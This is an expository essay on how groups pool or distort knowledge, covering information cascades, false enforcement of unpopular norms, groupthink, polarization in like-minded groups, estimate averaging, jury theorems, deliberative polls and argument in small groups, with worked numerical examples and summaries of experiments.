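According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, a cascade lasts forever if nothing disturbs it but is easy to break. Suppose that, after a thousand people have chosen X, somebody publishes a single hint for Y. The odds in favour of X fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person with a private hint for Y will then see odds of 8:5 in favour of Y and choose it. One public hint is enough to break the cascade because the thousand choices rested on the hints of the first two people.

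This only works if people realise how little evidence the crowd had. Someone who counts a thousand choices as a thousand separate judgements makes the mistake Nguyen compared to reading many copies of one newspaper, and will need far more persuading. But in laboratory experiments where subjects choose one after another, they go against the crowd more often than the model predicts, which breaks up many cascades.

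Open debate can stop a cascade because people have to give their reasons when they answer criticism. If the third person asked why the second had chosen X, the second might admit to having tossed a coin. Members of an insulated community may see only that everyone before them agreed.

### Pluralistic ignorance and the enforcement of doubted norms

People in a cascade copy others because they think the others know more, whereas in pluralistic ignorance they go along because they wrongly think the others sincerely agree. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, quote an older description of pluralistic ignorance as a situation in which "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes". They cite Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's finding that most students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students to be. The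 sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

Pluralistic ignorance can sustain a norm even though one honest remark could expose it, as the child's does in Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes. To explain why, Willer and colleagues proposed that people who conform without conviction worry that others will see through them, so they criticise dissenters to look sincere. The researchers call this false enforcement.

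In their first experiment, 52 students believed they were rating three wines with five other people over a computer network. Two of the cups came from the same bottle, and the third held the same wine with vinegar added. Four simulated tasters praised the first cup and gave the identical second cup very low marks, on average lower than they gave the vinegared wine. After the student answered, another simulated taster dissented by rating the two identical wines equally. Just over half the students marked the second cup below the first, but only three marked it below the vinegared wine.

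The students then graded one another's ability to judge wine. Those who had conformed graded the dissenter higher than they graded the other tasters when the grades were private, but lower when everyone would see them.

In a second experiment, 76 students read a passage of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, attributed to an invented Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Those who graded it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. As in the first experiment, students who had praised the passage gave its lone critic lower grades than its admirers when grading in public, but about the same grades when grading in private.

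Marking down a critic seems to make a person's public praise look more sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students read about a person who had praised the same passage in a group discussion, and guessed how that person had rated it in secret. They guessed an average of 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also marked down a critic's competence, and 6.31 if the person had graded everyone equally. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan explain in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that the argument implies groups will keep enforcing a norm as long as they have insecure members with a reason to look committed.

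The evidence is limited because the subjects were students who didn't know each other and had nothing to lose by criticising the dissenter. Willer and colleagues also inferred private beliefs from the difference between public and private grades instead of asking about them. In a pilot with 18 people, the simulated tasters praised wine with vinegar in it, and the students rejected their opinion. False enforcement therefore seems to need some uncertainty about whether the group is right. Such uncertainty is often present in questions of taste, scholarship and politics, where fierce attacks on a critic are poor evidence that the attackers believe what they are defending.

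### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis combined several of these pressures in a theory he called groupthink. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. He thought this was most likely when the group was cut off from outside advice, its leader announced a preference early and its members were under stress. Members would then keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and dismiss opponents as stupid or evil. Some would also shield the group from unwelcome information.

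Janis's main evidence was a set of disasters in American foreign policy, including the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor and the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He compared them with successes such as the Marshall Plan. But he knew how each case had ended when he chose it and looked for symptoms of groupthink, and a historian who knows that a plan failed will easily find doubts that somebody should have voiced.

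Case studies of failures also can't show that close-knit groups decide worse than others. If close-knit groups make 80% of a government's important decisions, they will make about 80% of its disastrous ones even if closeness doesn't affect how well they decide. A proper test would compare how often each kind of group fails, but researchers published fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink between 1972 and 1998.

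Experiments on conformity support some parts of the theory better than others. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with theatre tickets shows that a common goal can make people yield more. The evidence that closeness has the same effect is mixed. Bond and Smith found little difference between American studies in which the majority were the subject's friends or acquaintances and those in which they were strangers. They also cite a Japanese experiment that found much more conformity among friends, and another that did not find the expected differences. Janis did not think closeness was enough to cause groupthink. His list of symptoms gives committees reasonable warnings, but his cases do not establish that close-knit groups usually decide badly.

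### When following others is sensible

Following other people is often the best way to be right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review three decades of research and conclude that observing others can pool information efficiently, mislead people or stop them learning at all. Much depends on whether the others decided independently. If a hundred people each test a remedy and agree that it works, that is excellent evidence, but it is hardly better than one person's test if the rest just copied the first two.

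The subjects in Asch's classroom had good reason to question their own eyesight. If each person errs less than once in a hundred trials, three people who judge separately will all make a mistake on the same trial less than once in a million. The others' agreement was misleading only because they were following a script. Asch reports that many subjects who gave in did so despite suspecting that the others were following the first speaker like sheep, which would have made their agreement weaker evidence.

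Deferring to experts makes sense if people are free to object to what the experts say, as Mill insisted they should be. A patient has less reason to trust a clinic that fires any doctor who questions its treatment, even if the remaining doctors all agree on it.

Following others can be best for the individual but bad for the group. The third person in the queue is right to ignore a private hint, but everyone behind loses the information in it. Groups can avoid some of this loss by asking members to record their own judgement before they hear anyone else's. When Deutsch and Gerard had students do this and sign their answers, errors in the face-to-face sessions fell by almost two thirds.

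## What like-minded people gain and lose by pooling their views

Like-minded people can pool what they know by giving each other reasons or comparing estimates, but if everyone copies the first few speakers, the group knows little more than those speakers did. Researchers have found that discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme, but also that Republicans became more accurate about political facts after seeing other Republicans' estimates, as did Democrats after seeing other Democrats'. Both findings can be true because the groups exchanged different things and the researchers measured different things afterwards.

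### Why discussion makes like-minded people more extreme

Five people might rate a proposed carbon tax 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). If they compromised, they would meet at their average, 6.8. With group polarization, they end up further from the middle of the scale, perhaps at 8.

One explanation is that they draw on a one-sided pool of arguments. People who favour a tax mostly know reasons in favour of it. Suppose each of the five knows three reasons the others haven't thought of, and all five know the same objection, that fuel bills will rise. Before they talk, each weighs three reasons against one objection, and afterwards each weighs fifteen against that same objection. Nobody has lied or bullied anyone, and each person has responded sensibly to what the others said.

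Social comparison explains the shift differently. Many people like to think they hold the approved view a little more firmly than their neighbours do. Someone who gave the tax a 7 may have thought of herself as a keen supporter. When she learns that others are at 7 and 8, she no longer stands out, so she moves up, even if she hasn't heard their reasons.

These explanations have different consequences for accuracy. Fifteen sound reasons are stronger evidence than three, so a group that becomes more extreme by sharing them may be getting closer to the truth. But if five opponents could have listed fifteen objections, a rating near the middle makes more sense than an 8, and people who never talk to opponents can't easily find out whether those objections exist. A shift that comes from social comparison reflects no evidence about the tax. Since both processes raise the ratings, a researcher who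 sees only the ratings can't tell whether anyone has learned anything.

### Experiments on extremity

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, studied 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities disagreed more than they had before.

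Global warming is partly a factual question. If people's beliefs about the climate shifted with their politics, discussion among like-minded people moved the Boulder groups towards the scientific evidence and the Colorado Springs groups away from it.

The Colorado experiment had no mixed groups, so it can't show how much of the shift came from talking only to one's own side. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) included mixed groups in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*. They randomly assigned supporters of Britain's two largest parties, Labour and the Conservatives, to discuss a new government policy on immigration and asylum either with fellow supporters or in a mixed group. The 30-minute discussions took place over Zoom, according to *Echo Chambers Polarize*, de Kleer's summary for the American Political Science Association.

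After the one-party discussions, Labour and Conservative supporters were further apart on the policy than after the mixed ones. They also showed more affective polarization, meaning a bigger gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other. The effect on policy views appeared in both parties, but the effect on feelings came from Labour supporters. Hobolt and colleagues suggest that supporters of a party in opposition may be more susceptible. Their study covered only one topic under one government, so they could not rule out other differences between the parties as the explanation.

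Random assignment matters here because partisans choose their friends. In a survey that Hobolt and colleagues also report, Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative scored over 20 points higher on affective polarization than Conservatives with an even mixture of friends. Labour supporters showed the same pattern. Having mostly like-minded friends may make people hostile to the other party, but hostile people may also choose such friends or drive others away.

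Hobolt and colleagues call their one-party groups echo chambers, but in Nguyen's terms they were just like-minded groups, since half an hour with strangers is hardly enough to teach anyone to distrust outsiders. The result is also a difference between one-party and mixed groups, so part of it may come from mixed groups drawing people together, for instance because members had to imagine how the policy looked to someone on the other side.

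The online experiment by Li and colleagues measured how extreme members' views were before and after discussion, as distance from the neutral point of a seven-point scale (0 to 3). In the 88 one-sided groups, average extremity rose by 0.32 points from 2.08, roughly as if one member in three had moved a full point away from neutral and the others had stayed put. In the 303 two-sided groups it rose by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no change, so meeting opponents did not appear to make people more extreme on average. The discussions were anonymous, so members had little reputation to gain by outdoing each other, though they could still see where the others stood.

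Li and colleagues did not assign people to the two kinds of group at random, so the groups also differed in topic and starting opinions. After the researchers adjusted for these differences and for demographics, extremity still rose 0.23 points more in the one-sided groups than in the others, but the adjustment could not remove differences that nobody measured.

The one-sided groups also had a higher share of off-topic messages, by about six percentage points, and scored lower on an index of discussion quality. The index partly guarantees the lower score, because it gives a message no points for respecting counterarguments if the message mentions none, even when nobody in the group has raised one.

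Before the discussions, some participants watched an unrelated video for seven minutes, while others wrote down their thoughts about the policy on their own. The writers were 0.13 points more extreme than the video watchers. Someone thinking alone also draws on a one-sided pool of arguments, so some of the shift in Colorado might have happened without discussion.

These researchers' experiments support the claim that like-minded groups become more extreme. None of the experiments measured accuracy, so they are not evidence that such groups become less accurate.

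### What averaging can and cannot remove

When people estimate a number, researchers can check the answers. Rearranging the identity from the unemployment example gives the group's error:

error of the group average = average individual error − variance

Three like-minded people might estimate a quantity at 12, 14 and 19 when its true value is 10, so all three estimates are too high.

1. The members' squared errors are 4, 16 and 81, which average 33.7.
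2. The group's average estimate is 15, so its squared error is 25.
3. The members are 3, 1 and 4 away from that average. The squares of these distances are 9, 1 and 16, so the variance is 8.7.
4. Subtracting 8.7 from 33.7 gives 25, as the identity requires.

The members see the average, and each moves halfway towards it. Their new estimates are 13.5, 14.5 and 17. The group's average is still 15 and its error is still 25, but the variance falls to 2.2, which brings the average individual error down to 27.2. If they kept going until they all said 15, each member's error would be 25, and more averaging could not reduce it because they would all share the same error.

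Simple averaging can reduce the members' error by no more than the variance in their estimates, which for these three people is about a quarter of the error. A group whose members all took the same number from the same source has no variance and gains nothing. Members of a political party often vote the same way but disagree widely about statistics, so a one-party group can have plenty to gain. A community that teaches its members the numbers as well as the politics may have very little to gain.

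Averaging also doesn't make everyone more accurate. The members who moved from 12 to 13.5 and from 14 to 14.5 became less accurate. The whole improvement came from the member at 19, whose error had been large. This raises the question of whether someone who knows more than the rest of a group should listen to it.

Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six earlier papers. They judged each person's skill by their answers to other questions, so that one lucky guess would not count as expertise. Even people in the most accurate quarter were more likely to improve than to get worse after hearing from others.

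Pilgrim and Becker also worked out how much weight an expert should give to the group. The best weight on the expert's own estimate is the group average's expected squared error, divided by the sum of that error and the expert's own. If the expert's expected squared error is 4 and the group average's is 25, she should give her own estimate 25/29 of the weight, or 86%, and the group the other 14%. By this formula, an expert should always give the group some weight, however inaccurate it is.

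The formula assumes that the expert's errors are unrelated to the group's, which is doubtful in a like-minded group, whose members may have taken their mistakes from the same newspaper. In the example, the expert is typically off by about 2 and the group's average by about 5. If the correlation between their errors is above 0.4 (2/5), giving the group any weight will make her less accurate on average. An expert therefore has less to learn from people who share her sources than from equally inaccurate people who don't.

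### Why a one-party average can move towards the truth

Becker, Porter and Centola's experiments on one-party groups involved 2,240 people, according to the news site Inverse. Participants earned money for accurate estimates. Before revising their estimates, they saw only the average answer of other members of their party.

There was good reason to expect the groups to become less accurate. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a survey of simulation research, describes the hypothesis that the researchers tested. Democrats tend to underestimate the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States, and Republicans tend to overestimate it. If the most biased members of a party are also the least willing to revise their estimates, moderate members will drift towards them, and the party's average will move away from the truth.

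If the true value is still 10 and the three people estimate 12, 14 and 19, their pooled estimate depends heavily on which of them refuses to change their own.

| Who revises | Final estimates | Group average | Error of the group average | Average individual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 12, 14, 19 | 15 | 25 | 33.7 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 15 | 13.5, 14.5, 17 | 15 | 25 | 27.2 |
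| The most accurate member stays put | 12, 14.5, 17 | 14.5 | 20.3 | 24.4 |
| The least accurate member stays put | 13.5, 14.5, 19 | 15.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |

A person who stays put while others move towards him gains influence over the result. In this example, the stubborn member's original estimate makes up 44% of the final average and each of the others makes up 28%. If he is the most accurate of the three, it does no harm that the others give his estimate no special weight, because his stubbornness gives it extra weight anyway. If he is the least accurate, the members end up worse off than if they had never compared estimates.

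Becker, Porter and Centola's groups became more accurate, as would happen if the more accurate members had changed their estimates least. Polarization between the parties also fell, according to *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, although no Democrat was in contact with a Republican. If members had simply averaged their estimates, each party's average would have stayed the same. But if Democrats start too low and Republicans too high, and both move towards the true figure, they also move towards each other.

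Evidence on stubbornness comes partly from experiments in Becker's dissertation, in which people answered trivia questions, such as how many gumballs were in a jar, or made financial forecasts. Some revised their answers after seeing other people's estimates. Others revised without seeing any, so that Becker could separate the effect of learning from others from that of a second try. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, report that more accurate people in the trivia experiment revised their answers less. These people had more influence on the final average, even though everyone had the same number of contacts. They may have known that their answers were more accurate.

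Stubbornness alone doesn't give a member much influence over a group. A central person whom everybody in a network can see has a great deal of influence, and a talkative or persuasive person in a conversation can too. Whether that influence is likely to help depends on the share of members whose first estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth. In the example, the average is 15 and the true value is lower, as are two of the three estimates, 12 and 14. If one member chosen at random dominated the group, its average would move in the right direction two times in three. When the share is below half, a dominant member is more likely to move the average in the wrong direction.

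Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether people mislead each other depends on how their first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network. For this reason, exchanging numerical estimates has a fairly stable effect, while free discussion sometimes makes the group's average much better and sometimes much worse.

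Pilgrim and Becker describe the same contest in more general terms. They call it calibration when accurate members have extra influence, and herding when members with typical opinions do. A group's average tends to improve when calibration is stronger, but too much calibration can do harm because a group's best member is often less accurate than the group's average. They could not test this part of their theory directly, because they had no measure of each person's influence in the experiments they reanalysed.

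### Why arguments and estimates have different effects

People who only average their estimates cannot end up outside the range in which they began. If the five supporters of the carbon tax had exchanged ratings and moved part of the way towards the average, they would all still have been between 6 and 8. Their average could have risen to 8 at most, if the strongest supporter had never changed their rating. The whole group would reach 9 or 10 only if something pushed members beyond their starting range, such as a new argument or a wish to outdo the others. The participants in Becker, Porter and Centola's experiments saw no arguments and had no audience to impress.

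They also earned money for being right, whereas people who discuss immigration with fellow party members don't and are never told which policy was right.

Depolarization makes both parties more accurate only if the truth lies between their positions. If the truth lies beyond one party's position, that party's members have to become more extreme to become more accurate, like the doctors who suspected that smoking causes lung cancer.

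Becker, Porter and Centola's result doesn't generalise easily to a real community of partisans. Members of such a community mostly exchange arguments, anecdotes and signs of approval, and only occasionally numbers. Unlike the participants, they also choose whom they listen to. The experiments do show that hearing only from one's own party doesn't make people less accurate unless something else also goes wrong, such as the most biased members having the most influence.

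### Why votes can get worse

Better estimates can produce worse answers to a yes-or-no question, as they did when people guessed the calories in a meal. If the three people with estimates of 12, 14 and 19 had been asked whether the quantity, which was actually 10, was above 13, only the person at 12 would have correctly said no. After everyone had moved halfway to the group's average, that person's estimate would have been 13.5 and all three would have answered wrongly, even though their average squared error had fallen from 33.7 to 27.2.

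The result depends on the cut-off. If the question had been whether the quantity was above 16, two of the three members would have been right from the start, and the third would also have been right if the group had then converged on 15.

Becker and colleagues call this the crowd classification problem. When social influence enlarges a wrong majority, it also makes the group look more trustworthy. An outsider who learns that all three members say yes will probably take this as stronger evidence than two yes votes out of three, even though the only change is that the one correct member has given in.

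The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when a majority is likely to be right. *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* gives the usual statement of his jury theorem. If each voter chooses independently and is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is instead more likely than not to be wrong, a larger group is more likely to choose wrongly.

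| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A like-minded group can gain or lose by pooling its views, depending on the question. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans know that unemployment fell while Obama was president. A majority vote among 101 Democrats would almost certainly be right, and one among 101 Republicans would almost certainly be wrong. On a statistic that reflects well on a Republican president, the positions might be reversed. A group of 101 drawn equally from both parties would do about as well as a coin toss on either question. Mixing the parties removes the risk of near-certain error but also the chance of near-certain success, and people can't tell beforehand which they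 are giving up. To do better than a coin toss, members of the mixed group have to persuade each other with reasons.

The figures also depend on the voters being independent. If 101 people all take their view from one broadcaster who is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right 60% of the time, and adding another thousand followers doesn't change that. Wanting to belong has a similar effect. *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* includes a simulation of people who choose one after another and want to stay in the group because they expect to benefit from its knowledge later. Wanting to stay makes their individual choices less accurate and tilts them towards consensus, so an outsider can learn less from their majority.

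Discussion may lead a group to the right answer when a vote would not. In the mathematical model in *Voting, deliberation and truth*, a group of equally reliable people who are usually right, and who are good at judging one another's reliability, is no more accurate when it deliberates than when it votes. Deliberation's only advantage is that everybody ends up agreeing with the decision, whereas a vote would overrule a minority. If the members are usually wrong, a large group that votes is almost certain to choose wrongly, but one that deliberates may still reach the right answer, depending on its size and its members' initial beliefs. These results come from a model, and in Becker and colleagues' experiments, voters who saw each other's answers but not their reasons did not correct a wrong group decision.

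### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed a form of discussion to avoid these problems. In a deliberative poll, the organisers ask a representative sample of the public for their opinions on some issues. They give them balanced briefing materials, put them in small groups with trained moderators and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Then they ask for their opinions again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* defines deliberation as weighing the reasons for and against a course of action, and stresses that people can do this only under certain social conditions, such as civility.

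In *America in One Room*, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, according to Colorado Politics (2026). In the discussions they learned that undocumented immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats moved about as far on some issues, particularly expensive social programmes, according to The Gazette's *Finger pushing*.

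The Republicans were correcting factual mistakes about tax and crime, so their beliefs on those subjects probably became more accurate. The facts don't settle whether immigrants should have to leave, and an opinion doesn't become more accurate just by moving towards the middle. A Republican who had wanted them to leave for reasons unrelated to tax or crime would have had no mistake to correct.

It is also hard to say which part of the procedure changed people's minds. Hobolt and colleagues point out that everyone in Fishkin's poll was in a mixed group, so there is no like-minded group to compare them with. They also cite studies in which like-minded groups became less extreme, without meeting any opponents, when the organisers set strong norms of respect and openness to other opinions. Li and colleagues cite research on citizens' juries in which participants' attitudes shifted more while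 they were gathering information and thinking by themselves than during formal discussion.

These findings fit the explanation that like-minded people become extreme because they hear mostly arguments for one side. A good briefing paper can supply the missing arguments as well as an opponent can, but someone has to write it, and Mill doubted that people who reject a view could present it at its strongest. A representative sample of strangers also has no leaders with a reason to withhold the paper, as an insulated community might. Hobolt and colleagues deliberately left out the strong rules because they wanted discussions like the ones people usually have about politics. In those discussions, supporters of the same party moved further from the other side.

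## How argument and dissent correct errors in small groups

An opponent can notice a weak answer and press people on it, which a briefing paper on the other side's views cannot do. Psychologists and economists have studied such exchanges mostly in small groups working on questions with known answers, so they can check whether discussion removed mistakes or only produced agreement.

### How an objection removes an error

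The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in the 1960s that shows the process well. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. Solvers have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Many people choose E and 4. Suppose Maria, who is solving the puzzle with four other people, does so.

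1. Maria gives her reason. The rule mentions vowels and even numbers, so she wants to check one of each.
2. Another member tests this reason by asking which letter behind the 4 would break the rule. A vowel would obey it. So would a consonant, because the rule doesn't stop consonants from having even numbers.
3. Maria can't name a letter that would break the rule, so she drops the 4.
4. Somebody asks the same question about the 7. A vowel behind it would break the rule, so the group has to turn it over. The correct answer is E and 7.

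A group can fail to correct an error at any of these steps. If Maria had voted for E and 4 without saying why, nobody would have known what to object to. If the others had made the same mistake, they might not have asked about the 4. If she had worried about losing face, she might have kept it. Objecting to the 4 also doesn't identify the 7. Somebody has to think of it, which is why Popper wanted people to propose many theories as well as attack them.

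Groups do far better than individuals on this puzzle. When the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to American undergraduates in 1998, 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six (15 of 20). The experiment had two kinds of group, which reached 70% and 80%, and writers often cite only the higher figure. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu and from 20% to 63% in one by Hugo Mercier and colleagues.

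Groups do better partly because they are more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle. If 9% of people can solve it alone, a group of six has a 43% chance (1 − 0.91⁶) of including at least one solver, so only about 43% of groups would succeed even if every solver convinced the rest. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better, so some of them must have worked out an answer that no member had at the start. One person may see that the 4 is useless and another that the 7 matters, and they can combine the two points.

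### Biased advocates and fairer judges

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber explain why people who reason badly alone can reason well together. They argue that communication lasts only if it benefits both speakers and listeners, and that listeners need protection from speakers who mislead them. Listeners can believe only people they already trust, but then they lose useful information. If a speaker offers reasons, listeners can check them. Mercier and Sperber think that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments.

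Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. If they are right, people should be biased when they produce arguments, because someone trying to convince others looks for support rather than objections. They should be more careful when they listen, because a bad argument could mislead them. A person thinking alone has no one to check this bias. When group members disagree, each person collects reasons for one side and the others look for flaws, so the group can examine both sides thoroughly even though no member is impartial.

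There is good evidence that people can judge arguments. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard arguments for making every final-year student sit a comprehensive exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students had to. Students who would have had to sit the exam found the strong arguments much more persuasive than the weak ones.

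People easily find objections to claims that aren't their own. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment in which mock jurors chose a verdict and then heard an alternative, and nearly all of them could argue against the alternative.

Mercier and Sperber argue that groups don't solve Wason's puzzle just by following their cleverest member. Transcripts show that most people change their minds only after someone has thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. The cleverest member would also be an unreliable guide. The correlation between general intelligence and success on the puzzle is only 0.33, so intelligence accounts for about 11% of the variation. Extra effort doesn't explain the groups' success either, since paying people for correct answers has mostly failed to improve their reasoning.

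The theory is weakest on how fairly people judge arguments against a position they have already taken. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning to defend an opinion can distort a person's evaluations and let false beliefs persist. The students had a stake in the exam, but they had not spent years arguing about it. A committed partisan may treat an opponent's argument as something to defeat, as Mill feared. The theory's claim about evolution is harder to test than its claim about groups, but discussion could improve reasoning even if reasoning evolved for some other purpose.

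### Answers that people can demonstrate

Wason's puzzle has a demonstrable answer, meaning that people can show others it is correct by explaining why. On such problems, one member who understands the solution can usually convince the whole group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for argument to correct a group's errors. Members must share a way of judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic, and have enough information between them to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it. The person who has found it needs the ability, time and will to explain it.

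Some political facts meet these conditions better than others. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge whether 32 statements were true. Half were factual statements, mostly about American policy, and half were politicians' claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The students first gave their own beliefs, then voted in groups of five, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. In some sessions they voted without discussion, and in others they could first exchange typed messages for up to three minutes.

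Chat raised the average accuracy of group decisions from 53.1% to 59.7%, but results differed widely between statements. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as "easy" if more than 60% of students had leaned towards the correct answer at the start, and as "hard" if fewer than 40% had.

| Statements | Correct individual votes, no chat | Correct individual votes, chat | Correct group decisions, no chat | Correct group decisions, chat |
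| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

On easy statements, chat made individual votes more accurate but group decisions less accurate. This can happen because when people vote independently, their majority can be more accurate than they are individually. By the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem, if five independent voters each have a 77% chance of being right, their majority has a 92% chance. If each has only a 33% chance, the majority has about a 20% chance. The groups that voted without chat came very close to both figures.

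Groups that chatted voted unanimously 65–70% of the time, compared with 15–20% for groups that didn't. Chat improved individual votes, but a unanimous group is exactly as accurate as its members, so in most groups chat also removed the effect of majority voting, which had helped groups on easy statements and hurt them on hard ones.

On the easy statements, groups would still have been right about 92% of the time if members had found out which answer most of them favoured and then all voted for it. They were right 83% of the time, so unanimity alone doesn't explain the errors, and conversation must have led some groups away from a correct majority. Burdea and Woon suspect that people used the chat to express doubts, which made groups less sure of correct answers. An early or confident speaker could have had the same effect.

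Two statements show how much a group's accuracy depends on whether a member can demonstrate the answer. One was that the first modern Olympic Games, in 1896, took place in Rome. Every group that discussed it correctly rejected it, probably because it took only one member who remembered that the Games were in Athens. The other was a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun buyers. PolitiFact had rated it true, but every group got it wrong. A student who suspected that the claim was true could not prove it in three minutes, and "90%" may have sounded like a politician's exaggeration.

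Some groups hardly argued. One group discussed the false statement that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007. Four members wrote that they thought it was true, and nobody gave a reason. On harder statements, students wrote longer messages and more often used words such as "because" and "but", which may be why chat helped more on those statements.

Burdea and Woon conclude that communication is particularly valuable for complex problems. But their hard statements were the ones that most students got wrong, and a group usually doesn't know when most of its members are wrong, so it would have to decide whether to talk before knowing whether talking was likely to help. The division into easy and hard statements was also exploratory, because the researchers could not know in advance which statements would mislead people.

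### Reasoning about numbers

Numerical estimates fall between logic puzzles and political claims in how conclusively people can argue for an answer. Most people cannot prove how tall the Eiffel Tower is, but they can give reasons for thinking it is more than 100 metres. The experiment that Cosmos reported, in which the average of four group answers beat the average of 1,400 individual estimates, used questions of this kind. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, which took place at a live event with 5,180 people. Each person first answered eight questions, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, before everybody answered all eight again.

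The second individual answers had 31% less error than the first. Answering a second time can help by itself, but on the four questions that nobody had discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced error by less than 3%.

Navajas and colleagues found that a group's agreed answer was less biased than the average of its members' first estimates, so discussion removed some of the shared bias that averaging leaves behind. The groups' answers were also more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules the groups might have used to combine their estimates, such as taking the middle one or giving more weight to confident members.

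In a second experiment, 100 people went through the same procedure in a laboratory and then rated how they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10 on average, while "we averaged our estimates" scored between 3.5 and 5, depending on the question. These ratings fit the comparison with the seven rules, although people are not always right about how they made a decision, and arguing sounds more respectable than averaging.

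Argument can reduce shared bias because people who make the same bad guess may have different relevant knowledge. Five people might all think the tower is about 150 metres tall. If one remembers that it was once the tallest structure in the world, and another knows roughly how tall a cathedral spire is, together they have a reason to raise their estimate. They would not have found that reason by comparing guesses.

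If this is right, discussion should achieve little among people who all know the same things. Experimenters can't find five people who do, but they can easily copy a computer program. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, repeated the procedure with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They used three small models from different companies and had them exchange short messages in groups of three until they agreed.

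In one task, models estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar from a photograph. A mixed group's agreed answer had a squared error (on a logarithmic scale) about 16% lower than that of its members' average first estimate. The models improved less when they saw one another's numbers but exchanged no messages. Groups of three copies of the same model did no better by discussing than by averaging their separate answers. The pattern was the same when the models judged whether a conference had accepted or rejected research papers.

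The models also forecast 44 results in the 2026 football World Cup. Averaged group forecasts were more accurate than averaged separate forecasts for 31 of them. The averaged group forecasts were about as accurate as betting-market prices, although the models had no news from after July 2025 and bettors could use news up to kick-off.

The mixed groups did worse than Google's model alone on the jars and the football, and worse than Anthropic's alone on the research papers. Following the strongest model in the group would have worked better if it had been known in advance, but the strongest model changed from task to task. The comparison with people is also loose, because even a very like-minded group of people has more varied knowledge than three copies of one program.

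### Hidden profiles

Members of a group often have different pieces of the evidence and can solve a problem only by combining them. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied such problems in 1985. Researchers now call them hidden profiles, because the evidence is scattered so that no member alone can see which option is best.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Ben has three strengths, and all three people know about all of them. Ann has six, but each person knows about only two, and no two people know the same ones. Each person sees three strengths for Ben and two for Ann, so all three prefer Ben. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that Ann has six strengths to Ben's three.

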